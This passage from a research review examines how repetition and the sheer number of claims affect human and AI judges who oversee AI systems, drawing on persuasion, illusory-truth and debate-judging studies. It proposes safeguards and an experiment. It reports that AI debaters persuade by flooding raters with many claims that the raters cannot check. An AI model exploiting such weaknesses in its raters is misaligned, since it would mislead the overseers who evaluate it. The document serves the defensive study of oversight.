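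The amount of information seems to explain most of AI's persuasive advantage. AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the human debaters' message length and speed, the systems made about 12, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05).

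A judge may be unable to check 37 claims in a short conversation, which is a problem even if each appears only once. But making many different claims is not the same as repeating one, since each new claim may be a new reason to agree. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary how often persuaders restated a point, and they measured agreement with policies, which depends on values as well as facts.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Unlike these participants, raters may read AI-written text every working day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

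### One source or several

In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio tested whether people give more weight to a claim that three sources make than to one that a single source makes three times. They used true news headlines about 36 events. Participants first rated how interesting the headlines were, seeing some of the events three times, and then rated the truth of old and new headlines from 1 to 6.

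In the first experiment, the repeated headlines either kept the same wording or came in versions from different news outlets. In the second, the wording stayed the same, but a photograph beside each headline showed who had shared it, either one person three times or three different people. The third experiment compared one person repeating the same words with three people who each worded the headline differently.

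| Experiment | People | New | Same wording or one source | Different wordings or three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, wording | 262 | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| 2, source | 229 | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| 3, both | 227 | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised belief by 0.13 to 0.20 points, and neither the wording nor the number of sources made a detectable difference. The data were 8 to 12 times as likely if the two kinds of repetition had equal effects as they were if the effects differed.

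Participants could tell headlines that came from one person from headlines that came from three, though not well. In the second experiment, they estimated on average that 1.92 people had shared the first kind and 2.11 the second. The third of participants who remembered best also gave both kinds similar truth ratings. Pillai and Fazio suggest that people remembered something about the number of sources but didn't take it as a sign of how widely others agreed. In the third experiment, people thought that about 60 percent of social media users would believe a repeated headline, compared with 56 percent for a new one, however many sources had shared it.

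This suggests that a rater could find a model's claim more credible after seeing it in differently worded answers, as if several people had confirmed it. It also suggests that a debater could benefit from repeating a claim in different words. However, the sources were strangers in photographs, and participants had no particular reason to care who they were. A debate judge who sees which side makes each claim, and has to choose between the sides, might keep better track of who said what.

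### Could AI judges replace people?

AI judges have one clear advantage over human raters, who can't choose to forget the answers they read yesterday. A developer can give an AI judge each answer in a fresh session with no record of the others, so repetition across answers can't affect it unless the claim was also common in its training data. Within a single debate, the judge still has to read every restatement.

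Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran an early test of whether repetition within one session affects a model. They gave the same task to 1,000 people and to 1,000 simulated participants run on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Participants first rated statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, and then rated old and new statements on one of these qualities. Repetition raised truth ratings in both groups, but not ratings of the other qualities. It had no effect on truth ratings when participants had also rated truth the first time, so focusing on accuracy seemed to prevent the effect in the model, as it does in people.

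Newer models don't all behave this way. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) asked four small models to act as social media users and react to five successive news feeds. Each feed contained four posts, one of which appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that post and three new ones from 1 to 7. The 336,000 ratings covered importance, sentiment and interest as well as truth, because a model that rates repeated posts higher on everything may just favour what is familiar.

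The researchers found a different pattern in each model. Gemma-3-4b-it showed what they classify as a genuine illusory truth effect, although in their simpler analysis repetition raised its other ratings too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated repeated posts higher on every quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated them slightly truer but lower on other qualities. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth and was mildly sceptical of repeated content. In the three models whose truth ratings rose, the rise was larger for statements the model had rated low when they were new. That would be worrying in a judge, though statements with high ratings also had less room to rise.

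Ratings also depended heavily on the surrounding posts, so a test in a simulated news feed may not predict how a model would judge a debate. Developers would have to test each model on its intended task before trusting it to resist repetition.

Resisting repetition wouldn't be enough to make a model a good judge. Carro and colleagues tried the same versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama as debate judges, and all three became less accurate after reading the debates. Gemma fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Nobody has tested whether the repetition effect that Bouleimen and colleagues found in Gemma caused this drop, and both debaters had the chance to repeat themselves. Among stronger models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges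 Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers.

Several copies of one model don't provide independent opinions. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three identical models, judges in the minority changed their answer after discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it.

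### Practical measures

Recording a verdict on a claim at first sight has the best experimental support. For example, it removed the repetition effect for false headlines among content moderators. But those experiments used single headlines, so extending the result to claims inside long answers is only an inference. A rater would need to judge each claim separately, since a verdict on the whole answer could leave a background claim unexamined.

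An early verdict could also make people defend their first opinion. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people overseeing an AI system that is usually but not always right, treats this bias as a challenge for oversight. Carro and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because all their judges recorded a verdict before the debate and many still corrected it. But the researchers had no comparison group without an early verdict, so they couldn't measure the effect of recording one.

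Rotating raters between topics should limit how often each person sees the same claim, but this is untested. Hassan and Barber's results suggest that raters would have to move early, because the first showing of a claim added about as much belief as the next 26 together. Moving a rater after 20 encounters would therefore achieve little. Rotation would also lose useful experience, because someone who has seen a model make the same mistake many times may be better at recognising it.

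A tool that merges restatements would show a judge each claim once, along with who made it and what evidence they gave. No one seems to have tested this on people who judge AI. Pillai and Fazio's results suggest that the tool would have to merge paraphrases as well as identical sentences. Someone would also have to check the tool, particularly if it is an AI system, because it could drop a qualification or make one side's claim sound stronger.

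Developers could also limit the length of AI arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that limiting length and speed together makes AI less persuasive, but they did not test whether it makes people more accurate. It might not, because a shorter argument contains fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones.

Feedback reverses the repetition effect in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answers. When people oversee AI, the hardest claims to judge are those nobody can yet check. Developers could mix in questions with known answers and tell raters afterwards which claims were false. This should protect raters from those claims, but it's unclear whether it would make them more careful about others.

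Combining independent votes can cancel errors that differ from person to person. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighting human judges' votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, 65.3 percent after debate. But if repetition has made the same falsehood seem plausible to most of the judges, they will outvote the rest. Weighting by confidence could make this worse, since repetition also makes people surer of wrong answers.

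### The missing experiment

To test whether expertise protects people who judge AI, researchers would have to vary expertise and repetition in the same experiment. They could have pharmacists and tax accountants all judge AI-written debates about medicines and about tax. Each person would be a specialist on one subject and a layperson on the other, so researchers would not mistake a general difference between the professions, such as accountants being more cautious, for an effect of expertise.

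A few weeks beforehand, participants would answer open-ended questions about the facts behind the claims, mixed in with many other questions. The researchers could then separate the false claims that a pharmacist can refute from those that are merely in her field.

It is hard to vary repetition without changing the argument. In one version of a debate, an AI system might say once that a drug halves the risk of stroke. In the other, it would say so in all three turns, with no new evidence. To keep the two versions equally long, the first would have neutral sentences, such as a reminder of the question under debate, where the second has restatements. To test whether the boosts cancel out, the researchers would have the true side, the false side, both or neither repeat claims. They would also need to control the order of speaking, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment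 with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that taking turns can favour the second speaker.

Half of the participants would judge each claim when they first read it, and the rest would read the whole debate before judging anything. Everyone would then choose a winner, rate the truth of individual claims, and say how confident they are in each rating. A second test a week later would show whether any protection lasts.

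Having each person judge both subjects would also let the experiment use far fewer people. Suppose that repetition raises laypeople's ratings by 0.38 on a seven-point scale and specialists' ratings by half as much. Assume, too, that single ratings vary randomly by about 1.6 points, that people's true susceptibility varies by 0.65 of a point, and that each person rates 16 repeated and 16 unrepeated claims per subject. Comparing separate groups would then take about 320 specialists and 320 laypeople for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing each person's results inside and outside their field would take about 140 people in total, because differences in general susceptibility would cancel out. To rank individual judges by how easily repetition sways them, each person would have to rate more claims, probably about 48 of each kind.
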